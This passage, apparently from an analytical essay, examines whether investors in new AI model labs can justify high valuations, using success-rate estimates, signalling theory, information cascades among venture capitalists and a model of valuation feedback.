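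Still, customers who could leave have mostly stayed and bought more. Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Once a company has built a supplier's model into its software and procedures, switching to a slightly better one may not be worth the work.

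Market shares have nevertheless changed a lot. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 Menlo survey in which Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. Menlo has an interest in that number too, but Anthropic's revenue growth makes a large gain believable. Investors in neolabs can fairly conclude that no leader is safe. But Anthropic was already among the leading labs when the shift began, so the survey is weak evidence about a company that has yet to sell anything.

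Investors have already been wrong once about the field closing to new labs. Sequoia recalls that several labs gave up in 2024, but a year later Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek were claiming that talent mattered more than computing power, which Sequoia described as increasingly abundant by then. Sequoia invests heavily in model companies, so this view served its interests.

Radical Ventures now considers guaranteed computing capacity over several years a tighter constraint than money. Franzen notes that even Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than the cloud providers would sell it. None of the newcomers on Sequoia's list has taken the lead from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leaders seem to have little protection from one another but much more from new companies.

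### Methods the leaders may be neglecting

A newcomer has a better chance if the next advance doesn't depend on having the biggest cluster. Leading labs have a reason to neglect some ideas. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, so a project that might succeed in three years has to compete with the next release for chips and researchers. Neolab founders often know the neglected ideas from working at the leading labs. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

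The same fact can count against them, because their former employers know the ideas too. How quickly a large lab would respond depends on the method.

AMI Labs and World Labs are building **world models**, which learn from video, sensors or physical interaction, because they expect models trained on text to reach a ceiling. A robot could use a world model to compare several actions before trying one in the real world. A company that sells mostly chatbots and coding tools may have neither the data nor an immediate use for such a model. Google has both, since it owns YouTube, builds models for robots, and has a project, Genie, that already generates environments users can explore. If world models turn out to need enormous amounts of video, Google will be better placed than any startup.

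In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Ineffable Intelligence is betting on agents that learn mainly from such feedback in detailed simulators, where the score might depend on winning at Go, solving an equation or getting a molecule to bind. These agents could go beyond human examples because they don't depend on imitating them. But the leading labs also use reinforcement learning, and Joshi and colleagues describe the whole field as having moved to a "Reinforcement Learning-first" approach. Ineffable differs mainly in how much it wants a model to learn from its own experience instead of human text. If experiments showed that more experience works better, the leading labs could change the balance in their own training without starting again.

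Core Automation and Adaption Labs want to build models that learn continually, updating their weights as they work. At present a user can add new information to the prompt, but this doesn't change the weights. The main technical difficulty is that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. This is probably the method that large labs have the strongest commercial reason to postpone. A large lab can now test one model and serve it to everyone. If each customer's model kept changing, the lab would have to store and check many versions, and its pre-release safety tests would gradually become outdated. But even if a startup solved these problems, the large labs would still have the advantage of far more customers for their models to learn from.

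Another popular idea, getting AI to improve AI, is even less neglected. Discovery Loop, Noeri and Recursive all work on it. So does Anthropic, which Mowshowitz notes told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The new labs would have to do this better than Anthropic with fewer chips.

Magic and Poolside, which set out to build models for writing software, are already a warning from a narrower market. Radical Ventures cites them as examples of startups that the frontier labs overtook, with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding soon stopped being a neglected field once it was clear how much customers would pay.

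A method therefore helps a newcomer most if the leaders have a reason to avoid it even after they have seen it work. Continual learning might be such a method for a while. With the other methods, the startup mostly has a head start, and the case of DeepSeek and the reasoning models suggests that this can be as short as four months.

### Easy to enter, hard to defend

Investors who bet on another breakout lab need barriers to entry to be low while it catches up with the leaders, then high enough to protect its profits from the next newcomer. When they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have no moat, they imply that the business is easy for competitors to enter, yet valuing a future winner at $1 trillion assumes that its profits will be safe for many years.

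The chance of a large payoff is the chance that a lab reaches the frontier multiplied by the chance that it then keeps the profits.

| Barriers | Chance of reaching the front | Chance of keeping the profits | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| High throughout | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Low at first, higher later | 10% | 50% | 5% |

No single state of the market offers both the 10% from the easy field and the 90% from the protected one, which multiply to 9%. Of the three cases in the table, only rising barriers give Ineffable's investors more than the 3% chance of a trillion-dollar exit they need.

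Anthropic's history fits that case. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used a net total of less than $10 billion of investors' money to become a leading lab, with customers paying for the rest. Several neolabs could raise that much. As Anthropic grew, its computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, by Parekh's calculation.

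Neolabs face the same barrier that now protects Anthropic. AP reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. That one year's spending is well above the roughly $40 billion that Radical Ventures counts for all neolabs since 2024. The commitments could hurt Anthropic if demand disappoints. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing listed contracts worth $630 billion, and that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. But a rival's financial trouble would not by itself give a new lab customers or chips.

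A lab could get around this barrier with a method that needs far less computing power, but rivals could then copy the method at little cost. The lab would need to keep it secret for long enough to build a lasting advantage, such as a large customer base or a supply of data that nobody else has. Secrecy is hard because, as Sequoia points out, researchers are on short contracts and rivals can hire them at any time.

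The length of the lead matters less than what the lab can do with it. Six months with the best model is worth billions of dollars to a company that already has 11,900 large customers, a sales force and data centres, but would be worth much less to a lab selling for the first time. Anthropic had one of the better models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year.

A new lab could also earn lasting profits by specialising, even if entry is easy. In May 2026 the German software company SAP bought Prior Labs, which makes models for data in tables, and committed more than €1 billion to it. Joshi and colleagues explain that general language models weren't good enough at working with this kind of data. A specialist may face less competition from the leading labs, but its market is usually smaller. A sale at about €1 billion would be an excellent result for investors who bought in at a tenth of that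 price, but those who bought in at $5 billion would face a heavy loss.

A winner also may not need much of a moat. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year even though customers move between them. If demand for AI keeps growing fast enough, a third or fourth company could prosper in the same way. This answer depends more on the size of the whole market, and less on a lab's secrets, than the others do. That company would have to pay for a new leading model every few months, and a price war could remove most of the profit.

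Early investors could also profit by selling their shares before competitors catch up, but the buyers would then face that competition.

### How far two successes should move the odds

Before ChatGPT, at least eight independent companies set out to train large general-purpose language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Two of these eight, or 25%, became giants. That success rate would justify every price on Etzioni's list, even Project Prometheus's, which requires a rate of 23%.

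This list includes only companies people remember. It omits labs that never raised much money, changed their plans early or closed quietly. The choice of field adds to the bias. Investors study AI labs closely only because some of them succeeded, so they overlook fields in which every startup failed.

A simple calculation can allow for the missing labs. Suppose an investor starts from the belief that 1% of ambitious research startups become giants. The investor can treat this belief as if it were earlier data, and then add the real data:

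new estimate = (earlier successes + observed successes) ÷ (earlier labs + observed labs)

Two investors might both start by believing that 1% of labs succeed, but one holds that belief more firmly. The firm belief might carry as much weight as evidence from 100 earlier labs with one success, and the loose belief only as much as 20 labs with 0.2 successes. New evidence therefore moves the second investor's estimate further. The table shows both investors' estimates for different numbers of comparable labs, including the forgotten ones. It counts OpenAI and Anthropic as either one success or two, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two cases are not really independent.

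| Comparable labs | Firm belief, one success | Firm belief, two successes | Loose belief, one success | Loose belief, two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic should raise the estimate of a new lab's chance of breaking out, but to a few per cent at most in nearly every case. The estimate depends more on the number of forgotten failures than on whether Anthropic counts as a separate success. Nobody knows that number, but thirty seems a reasonable guess, and it gives a chance of between 1.5% and 4.4%. That range includes the 3% that Ineffable's investors need but is far below the 19% that Safe Superintelligence's investors need.

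These figures are for an average lab and assume that conditions are as good as they were for the earlier labs, but there are now many more competitors. If the market has room for exactly one new giant, each of 70 equally good labs has a 1.4% chance of becoming it, and each of the 119 labs in the Leonis count has a 0.8% chance. Investors who believe that another breakout lab will emerge fund more labs, which reduces each lab's chance.

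Murphy, who made one of the most successful bets of this kind, expects most of the newcomers to do badly. He counts more than 70 new model labs, many of which raised $1 billion in their Series A and $2 billion to $3 billion in their Series B. He predicts some astonishing acquisitions and many large failures. As an Anthropic shareholder, he benefits if investors are wary of its would-be rivals. But a few weeks after the interview, Menlo helped fund Noeri, a new lab, in a round about a tenth the size of the Series A rounds he had criticised.

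His prediction is compatible with the belief that another breakout lab will emerge. If each of 70 labs had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, there would be a 76% chance of at least one success, but on average more than 68 would fail. An investor can therefore be fairly confident that some lab will break through but still have no good reason to invest in a particular one at a particular price.

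To justify a high price, an investor needs evidence about the lab itself. The most generous estimate for 30 comparable labs is a 4.4% chance of success, while Safe Superintelligence needs 19%. To close that gap, the evidence would have to be about five times as likely to appear in a lab that will succeed as in one that will fail.

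## What investors judge by when there is no product, and why they follow one another

Few neolabs can show investors revenue. Even among the 16 labs in the Leonis count that disclose it, valuations don't follow revenue closely. According to Sina Tech, investors value Mistral and the robotics company Skild at $14 billion each, although Mistral's annual revenue is about $400 million and Skild's is $30 million.

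For the other 103 labs, investors look at the founders' records, the researchers who join, the investor who leads the round, contracts for computing power and the results of private tests. Investors want to know what the research will produce, but Leonis notes that such indicators mostly describe what goes into it.

### When a signal is informative

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signalling in the early 1970s. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but they can learn something about it from a degree, provided that able people find degrees easier to get than others do.

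Investors learn nothing from a lab's promise to build superintelligence, because a weak lab can make the promise as easily as a strong one. They learn more from a model that beats rival models on a task the investors chose themselves, since a weak lab would struggle to build one.

A signal's strength is the share of future successes that show it divided by the share of future failures that do. Suppose 60% of the labs that will succeed have a feature, and 12% of the labs that will fail have it too. The ratio is five, which is about the strength needed to justify Safe Superintelligence's price. If instead 95% of successes and 90% of failures have the feature, seeing it raises a 4.4% chance of success only to 4.6%.

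### Founders' records

Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run close to the frontier. Someone who has led one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has a rare skill, and a weak researcher can't easily fake that record. The record is good evidence that the founder can build a strong model, but weaker evidence that a new research idea is right or that customers will pay for it.

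The record also does little to distinguish one neolab from another, because nearly all of them have it. On Etzioni's list in GeekWire, DeepMind alumni lead four of the twelve labs, OpenAI alumni lead two, and Stanford and Berkeley professors lead most of the rest. About four-fifths of the founders have PhDs, and most of the others left a PhD programme to start their companies. An investor choosing among these twelve is close to the 95%-and-90% case.

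Etzioni also names three companies that raised money on their founders' reputations and then disappointed. Magic Leap raised $3.5 billion over nine years, and its augmented-reality headset flopped. The video service Quibi raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months. Inflection raised $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired most of its team. Anthropic's founders also had an excellent record, but Etzioni picked his three examples because they failed, so they don't show how often well-known founders fail.

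Thinking Machines shows how much money a reputation can raise. In April 2025, when Mira Murati was reportedly seeking $2 billion, outsiders knew little about the company beyond a general mission statement on its website. They knew more about the people involved. *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (Garfinkle, 2025) lists John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as chief scientist and the former OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and Bob McGrew as advisers.

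One investor who heard Murati's pitch called it "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she "couldn't answer any questions" about what she was building. The journalist Derek Thompson reported the remark, and Etzioni repeats it. It is one anonymous person's account, and Murati may have had a good reason to say little. Rivals can copy a research idea quickly, so a lab with a valuable idea has reason to keep it secret. Investors therefore couldn't tell from her silence whether she had a valuable idea, but they still put in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

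### Evidence on betting on people

Investors in ordinary startups also rely heavily on the founders. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Of these firms, 47% named the team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, while 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. Among early-stage investors, 31% said they didn't forecast cash flows, and 17% used no quantitative measure to evaluate a deal.

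People don't always know why they make a decision, so an experiment is better evidence than a survey. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran one on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors. AngelList regularly emailed its members about promising startups. Each email described the business and could also include the team's background, its "traction" (such as revenue or user growth) and the names of its current investors. AngelList included each of these only if it was impressive enough. A team's background might qualify if its founders had studied at Stanford or worked at Google.

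In the summer of 2013, the researchers sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors. They randomly left out some of the qualifying information, so that different investors saw different information about the same company. Investors clicked through to the company's full profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. The table shows how much each kind of information changed that percentage. The last column shows the result the researchers would have got without the random omissions.

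| Information in the email | Effect in the experiment | Apparent effect without the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team's background | +2.2 percentage points | +4.6 points |
| Traction | +1.6 points, not statistically significant | +3.7 points |
| Current investors | +1.0 point, not statistically significant | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |

Without the random omissions, the effects look larger because good teams, good ideas and good sales tend to occur together. Any claim that pedigree predicts success therefore calls for caution, since strong founders may also choose better projects.

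The experiment shows that the team's background attracts investors. It doesn't show that the team matters much more to them than traction, because the two figures, 2.2 and 1.6, are close. The startups were also tiny compared with neolabs, as the median company wanted to raise $1.3 million.

A founder's background could matter for two reasons. Someone with excellent alternatives gives up a lot to choose a startup, which suggests that the idea is good. Or the founder may be better at running the company. Investors who knew the industry responded just as strongly to the team as other investors did, even though they could judge the idea themselves, which suggests that the first reason is not the only one. Bernstein told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that such investors still need someone else to carry out the idea. In the published version of the study, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws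 (2017) conclude that investing on the strength of the team is a rational strategy.

In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) reached a different conclusion by following 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to about three years after they went public. The "jockey" is the management and the "horse" is the business. Only one company changed its main line of business, but many changed their managers. The chief executive from the business plan was still in charge at 72% of the companies when they went public, and at only 44% about three years later. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg advise investors to put somewhat more weight on the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea.

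However, the paper acknowledges that all 50 companies went public. Any companies with equally good ideas that weak founders ruined would be missing from the sample, so it can't show how often a good business survives a bad team.

Neolabs are also at an earlier stage. Kaplan and his co-authors found more management turnover at companies that already had more patents, equipment and other assets that stay when people leave. About half of the companies stressed their staff's expertise in the business plan, but only 16% still did by the time they went public. A new lab has little besides its people's knowledge, so investors have good reason to care who those people are. But they still need to judge the research idea, because a famous founder with the wrong idea may spend $1 billion before finding out.

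### Who joins the lab

A researcher who leaves a leading lab for a new one may know more about the founders' plans than any investor does. According to Leonis, OpenAI or DeepMind may offer a senior researcher tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay. Someone who turns that down for shares in a startup probably believes in the startup.

The signal is weaker when the startup pays a similar amount, as a lab with a high valuation often can, or when the researcher can easily go back. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders of Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. OpenAI's head of applications said the hiring had been under discussion for several weeks. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that on the same day Murati told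 her staff she had fired Zoph.

Another co-founder had already left for Meta, so three of the original six were gone within a year of the company's launch, according to The Decoder. The departures came while Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and they reportedly unsettled investors. Sina Tech reported that the round never closed. The departures may not have caused this, but the team had helped justify the company's first valuation, and investors who pay for a team can lose part of it suddenly.

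Investors may learn more from departures than from arrivals, because a new recruit knows the lab mainly from its founders' description, while someone who leaves has seen the experiments. But people also leave because of quarrels or better offers, so one resignation doesn't prove that the research is failing.

### Computing contracts and private tests

A contract for computing power shows that a lab can run large experiments, and a lab without chips will probably fail however good its ideas are. But a weak lab with $1 billion can pay for the same chips as a strong one. Once investors know how much a lab has raised, they learn little more from its computing budget.

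Investors might learn something from a supplier's decision to sell chips to a lab if chips are scarce and the supplier has to choose among customers. But the supplier mainly needs to know whether the lab can pay, and it may have its own reasons to support the lab. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has invested in nine of Etzioni's twelve labs and 34 of the 119 in the Leonis count.

Test results could be the best signal because they measure the research itself, but labs choose which results to show. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests, and its method has a 5% chance of looking impressive on each by luck alone. The chance of at least one impressive result is 64%. An investor who sees only that result can't tell this lab from one whose method works.

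An investor can reduce the problem by choosing the task after the lab has finished training its model, or by asking to see every result. Biotech investors can rely on the rules for clinical trials, but investors in a neolab have to negotiate for either safeguard. A lab with many eager investors can refuse, so the most sought-after labs may face the least scrutiny.

Several of these signals also have the same cause. A famous founder attracts good researchers and a well-known lead investor, whose money pays for the computing contract. Three independent signals that each doubled the odds of success would together multiply them by eight, but if the second and third appear only because of the first, the odds just double. Investors who count the founder, the team and the computing contract separately can easily think they have much more evidence than they do.

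### Who leads the round

A young company can gain credibility from its investors' reputation. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) measured how much founders will pay for this. Hsu surveyed technology startups that had applied to a course at MIT and found 51 that had received more than one offer for their first professional funding round, with 148 offers in all. By comparing offers to the same company, he could separate the effect of the investor's reputation from the effect of the company's quality.

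Only 43% of these startups took the offer with the highest valuation. The odds that founders accepted an offer were about three times as high when the investor had more experience than most in the company's industry. These investors also paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. A founder might therefore accept a valuation of about $18 million from a respected firm over $20 million from an unknown one.

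The founders may have been paying for help as well as for a name. Experienced investors can introduce a startup to customers and recruits, and founders were more likely to accept offers from firms they rated highly for such contacts. But the name alone has some effect. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues told randomly chosen job seekers on AngelList that a startup had a top-tier investor. They showed more interest in the startup than job seekers who weren't told, especially if it was at an early stage. Telling job seekers that a startup had recently raised money had no effect.

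A good lead investor can improve a lab's chances even without special knowledge of the research, because other people believe the endorsement. The lab's later success may therefore not show that the investor judged the research well.

Hsu lists three conditions for an endorsement to be credible. The endorser must have a reputation to lose, the possible loss must be larger than the gain from a false endorsement, and the company must pay something for it. Endorsements of neolabs meet the first two only weakly. Everyone expects most neolabs to fail, so a venture firm can back a failed one without much embarrassment. The third condition may not hold, because when several firms compete to lead a round, the respected one may have to pay more than its rivals instead of less.

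A firm can also back several competing labs. Sequoia is among the lead investors in five of Etzioni's twelve, so its backing may distinguish those five from labs it turned down, but it can't help anyone choose among them. A firm may also join a round without much conviction, as Menlo did with Anthropic in 2023, mainly to position itself to lead the next one.

### How a cascade starts

Investors who treat other investors' choices as evidence can end up ignoring what they have found out themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone is rational. In an information cascade, people follow the choices of those before them whatever their own information suggests.

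Suppose half of all labs are good and half are bad, and an investment is worth making if the lab is more likely to be good than bad. Investors decide one after another. Each has done private research, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier investors decided but not what their research found.

1. The first investor has only her own research, so she joins if it is favourable and declines if it isn't.
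2. The second investor sees her join and knows that her research was favourable. If his is favourable too, he joins. If it is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out, the chance is exactly 50%, and he tosses a coin.
3. The third investor sees that both have joined, but her own research is unfavourable. She has to work out how likely all this would be for a good lab and for a bad one.

| What the third investor knows | If the lab is good | If the lab is bad |
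|---|---|---|
| The first investor joined | 70% | 30% |
| The second investor then joined | 85% | 65% |
| Her own research is unfavourable | 30% | 70% |
| All three together | 17.9% | 13.7% |

The 85% is the 70% chance that the second investor's research was favourable, plus half of the remaining 30% for the coin toss. For a bad lab, the figure is 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%. The last row is the product of the three rows above it. The chance that the lab is good is therefore 17.9 ÷ (17.9 + 13.7), or 57%, so the third investor joins even though her own research was unfavourable.

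She would have joined whatever her research had shown, so the fourth investor learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. Even if a hundred investors join, their decisions reflect only the information of the first two.

Under these assumptions, a group of investors of any size makes the right choice about 75% of the time, hardly better than one investor working alone. If they had pooled their research and gone with the majority, ten investors would have been right 90% of the time and twenty 97%. Etzioni reports that rounds for the labs on his list typically include ten to twenty investors.

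Bad luck at the start can also keep a good lab from getting any money. If the first two investors decline, the third declines too, even if her own research is favourable. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which transplant patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

### Cascades when success is rare

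The argument doesn't require half of all neolabs to succeed, which nobody expects. If 3% of labs succeed and investors need a 3% chance to break even, the estimated chance of success rises to 8.6% once two investors have joined. A third investor whose own research is unfavourable lowers that estimate to 3.9%, which is still above 3%, so she joins too. About a quarter of the labs that will fail attract every investor, and 91% of the labs that attract every investor fail.

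In the model, if twenty investors pooled their research, only about half of the funded labs would fail. Real investors would do much worse because their research isn't independent: they read the same CVs and hear the same pitch. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 20% of deals came from other investors and more than 30% from professional contacts, so a venture capitalist has often heard a colleague's opinion before meeting the founders. Investors who share their opinions may know more than those in the model, but fewer of their opinions are independent.

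Professionals sometimes follow others against their own information. The 2021 review cites an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals copied earlier participants' wrong choices. But in the AngelList experiment, experienced investors didn't respond significantly to the names of a startup's current investors, while people who had never invested did. If experience makes investors less likely to follow others, cascades should be less common among leading venture firms than among wealthy individuals and other newcomers. A venture capitalist who has seen hundreds of software startups may still have little experience judging a new theory of reinforcement learning, though.

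A cascade can end quickly because so little information supports it. Suppose that after a hundred investors have joined, bad news comes out that is as reliable as one investor's private research. In the first example, an investor whose own research is unfavourable would now see only a 36% chance that the lab is good, and would decline. The loss of well-known researchers could be such news, and may put off new investors even after dozens have joined.

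### Why prices don't stop it

In a stock market, the price should rise as people buy, which gives later investors a reason to use their own information. Suppose a share will be worth $1 if a lab is good and nothing if it is bad, and starts at 50 cents. After two purchases based on favourable research, it costs 84 cents. A third investor with unfavourable research would value it at only 70 cents, so she wouldn't buy, and other investors could infer what she found.

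*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that such price changes prevent herding if traders are unsure only about how an event affects an asset's value. Romano's review, *Informational cascades in financial economics*, likewise concludes that cascades rarely occur in markets where prices adjust continuously.

A funding round works differently, because everyone pays the lead investor's price. When a second and third firm join, the shares look more valuable but cost no more, as in the cascade example. An investor who thinks the price is too high can only stay out, because there is no open market for betting against the lab.

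In the model, everyone can see who declined, but in practice outsiders usually don't hear about refusals, because funding announcements name only the investors who joined. Ten well-known investors are much less impressive if the founders approached fifty than if they approached twelve, so anyone who sees only the ten names is likely to overestimate the lab.

Prices do have some influence. Firms compete to lead a round, so the lead's price may already reflect strong demand, and later rounds usually cost more if the first went well. But Avery and Zemsky also found that herding can push prices well away from an asset's value, at least for a while, when traders are unsure how good other traders' information is. Neolab investors face similar uncertainty, because a later investor rarely knows which earlier ones examined the research and which followed the lead.

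### Reputation and the fear of missing a winner

Venture capitalists also have a personal reason to follow one another. Their careers depend on whether limited partners think they are skilled, which limited partners judge partly by comparing them with their peers. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which a manager copies another manager's decision in order to protect a reputation for ability.

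A simplified version of their argument starts with two investors, each with a 50% chance of being skilled. Skilled investors all see the same evidence about a lab, which is right 70% of the time. Unskilled investors do no better than a coin toss. Limited partners see who invested and whether the lab succeeded, assume that each investor acted on their own view, and then revise their opinion of the second investor.

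| What happened | Chance that the second investor is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both invested, and the lab failed | 53% |
| Only the second invested, and the lab failed | 20% |
| Both stayed out, and the lab succeeded | 53% |
| Only the second stayed out, and the lab succeeded | 20% |

If both investors make the same mistake, the second one's reputation doesn't suffer, because the same evidence can mislead skilled people, but if he is wrong alone he looks incompetent. Copying the first investor is therefore safer for his reputation, even if he privately disagrees and would lose money by it. So he may fund a lab that he thinks is bad, whereas in a cascade he follows because he thinks the lab is probably good.

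Venture investors in GeekWire's year-end regional survey said the AI bubble was worst at the early stages, where a good story can take the place of real progress. People who believe this may still invest if their competitors do, though the survey doesn't show that these investors did so.

The last row of the table also helps explain the fear of missing out. An investor who passes on the next Anthropic while rivals invest makes a large and very public mistake. The missed gain can also be many times the amount the investor would have risked, as it was for the state pension funds that refused Menlo's special fund.

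Etzioni thinks that investors in these labs are pricing for "the second coming of OpenAI". Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least one of them is a lead investor in seven of the twelve labs on his list. They may be repeating a strategy that worked rather than making up for a missed chance. Regret is a more likely motive for the firms that follow them into these deals, although there is little direct evidence of how many missed the earlier companies or how much that affects their decisions.

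Fear of missing a winner can be reasonable, because a few companies produce most of venture capital's profits. But it can also lead to what Marks calls lottery-ticket thinking, in which investors don't check the odds because the prize is so large.

### When it makes sense to follow

It often makes sense for an individual investor to follow others. A small fund with no AI researchers might judge a lab correctly 55% of the time. If it can invest at the same price as a group that is right 75% of the time, it should copy that group, which also saves it the cost of doing its own research. Once a cascade has begun, even a careful investor has no financial reason to pay for a technical review, because the result wouldn't change the decision.

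When investors follow one another, everyone who comes later is worse off, because an independent review might have exposed a weak lab or won funding for a strong one that the first few investors had turned down. The investor who paid for that review would receive only a small part of the benefit, so each investor does less research than the group needs. Competition for places in a round makes this worse, since an investor who spends a month testing a model may find that the round has closed.

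A long list of investors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the cascade example, the first two decisions to join multiply the odds that a lab will succeed by about three, and the next eighteen provide no further evidence. This raises a 4.4% chance of success to about 12%, below the 19% needed to justify Safe Superintelligence's price. If all twenty investors had researched the lab independently before learning who else was interested, a favourable majority would have multiplied the odds by about thirty.

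## How a high valuation helps bring about the next one

A lab with a high valuation can hire better researchers and buy more chips. Both may improve its research, and better research justifies a higher valuation in the next round. This is why Leonis, in the report Sina Tech published in Chinese, describes a neolab's valuation as an input to the business rather than an output. But the next valuation can also be higher just because the last one was high, even if the research hasn't improved.

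### How a high price pays for researchers and chips

Most neolabs can't match the cash that the largest companies offer researchers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that established companies offer top researchers cash packages running into the millions, and that neolabs can't afford many of these. A neolab can offer shares instead, and when its valuation is high, it needs fewer shares to make an offer of the same value.

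Suppose a lab wants to hire someone whose employer is offering $50 million to stay, and it offers shares worth the same amount on paper. The table shows what this costs the lab at different valuations. The third column is for a lab that has set aside 10% of its shares for such offers. The last column shows what each recruit's shares would be worth if the lab later sold for $1 billion, ignoring dilution and investors' right to get their money back first.

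| Lab's valuation | Part of the company that $50 million buys | Offers the lab can make | Value of one offer in a $1 billion sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 3.3% | 3 | $33 million |
| $6 billion | 0.83% | 12 | $8.3 million |
| $12 billion | 0.42% | 24 | $4.2 million |
| $40 billion | 0.125% | 80 | $1.3 million |

A high valuation lets the lab make many more offers, but each recruit takes on more risk. The offer is worth $50 million only to someone who believes the valuation. According to Rosenberg and Kotite, some researchers think neolabs are safer employers because large funding rounds let them operate for longer, while others think that a high valuation before there is a product is a risk in itself. Both groups have a point, since a large round at a high valuation makes the job safer but the shares riskier.

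Recruits also compare these shares with ones they could sell sooner. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta have given researchers stock that they could turn into cash within months. In January 2026, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have the same advantage after going public. Anthropic has since gone public, which makes a neolab's shares less attractive to recruits.

A higher valuation also lets a company raise more cash for the same stake. If Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation is post-money, the investors who put in $1 billion in October 2026 got about 17% of the company. At its January valuation of $1.5 billion, the same $1 billion would have bought 40%, and the founders might have settled for a smaller round.

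The lab can spend the cash on chips, although money doesn't guarantee a supply. Kahn and Goldman point out that the established labs buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority. But most neolabs have no customers to serve, so they can use nearly all their computing power for research.

### What the money changes and what only the price changes

The money a lab raises and the price investors put on it have different effects. If a foundation gave a lab $1 billion, the lab could hire people and run experiments even though nobody had valued it. If instead an employee sold a few shares to an outsider at four times the last price, the lab's offers to recruits would look more generous and its investors would feel richer, but it would have no more cash or chips, and its research would be the same.

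How much capability the money creates depends on what was holding the lab back. Suppose a lab has a dozen separate ideas, and each costs $100 million to test and has a 1% chance of working. With $200 million, the lab can test two and has a 2% chance of at least one success. With $1.2 billion, it can test all twelve, and the chance rises to 11%. That could justify a much higher valuation. But a lab with a single idea that it can already afford to test gains much less from another $1 billion.

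Some of the gain is also a loss to other labs. If only a few thousand people can lead a large training run, a lab that hires one of them takes that person from another employer. Carina Hong, who runs the AI company Axiom Math, told Business Insider (*Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options*, 2026) that Thinking Machines tries to hire away more of her researchers than any other company. Thinking Machines has itself lost many people to Meta and OpenAI. An investor with shares in several labs may be funding both sides of this competition, which raises researchers' pay without adding researchers. But there is a real gain when someone moves to test an idea that the old employer wouldn't fund.

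The remaining effect is on the price alone. Leonis observes that investors judge neolabs partly by how fast their valuations have risen, and calls this circular, because they are then measuring investors' enthusiasm and paying more partly because of it.

### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows how much the feedback can matter. Its numbers are invented, and it isn't an estimate for any real lab.

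next valuation = F + k × last valuation

F is what investors would pay, in billions of dollars, on independent evidence of worth if there had been no earlier round. The feedback strength, k, is how much the next valuation rises for every extra dollar in the last one. The valuation stops changing when it reaches F ÷ (1 − k).

When F is 2, a lab with no feedback is worth $2 billion in every round. The table starts from that price and adds feedback of different strengths, while the evidence stays the same.

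| Round | k = 0.6 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Second | $3.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Third | $3.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Fifth | $4.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $10 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Tenth | $5.0 billion | $13.0 billion | $20 billion | $31.9 billion |
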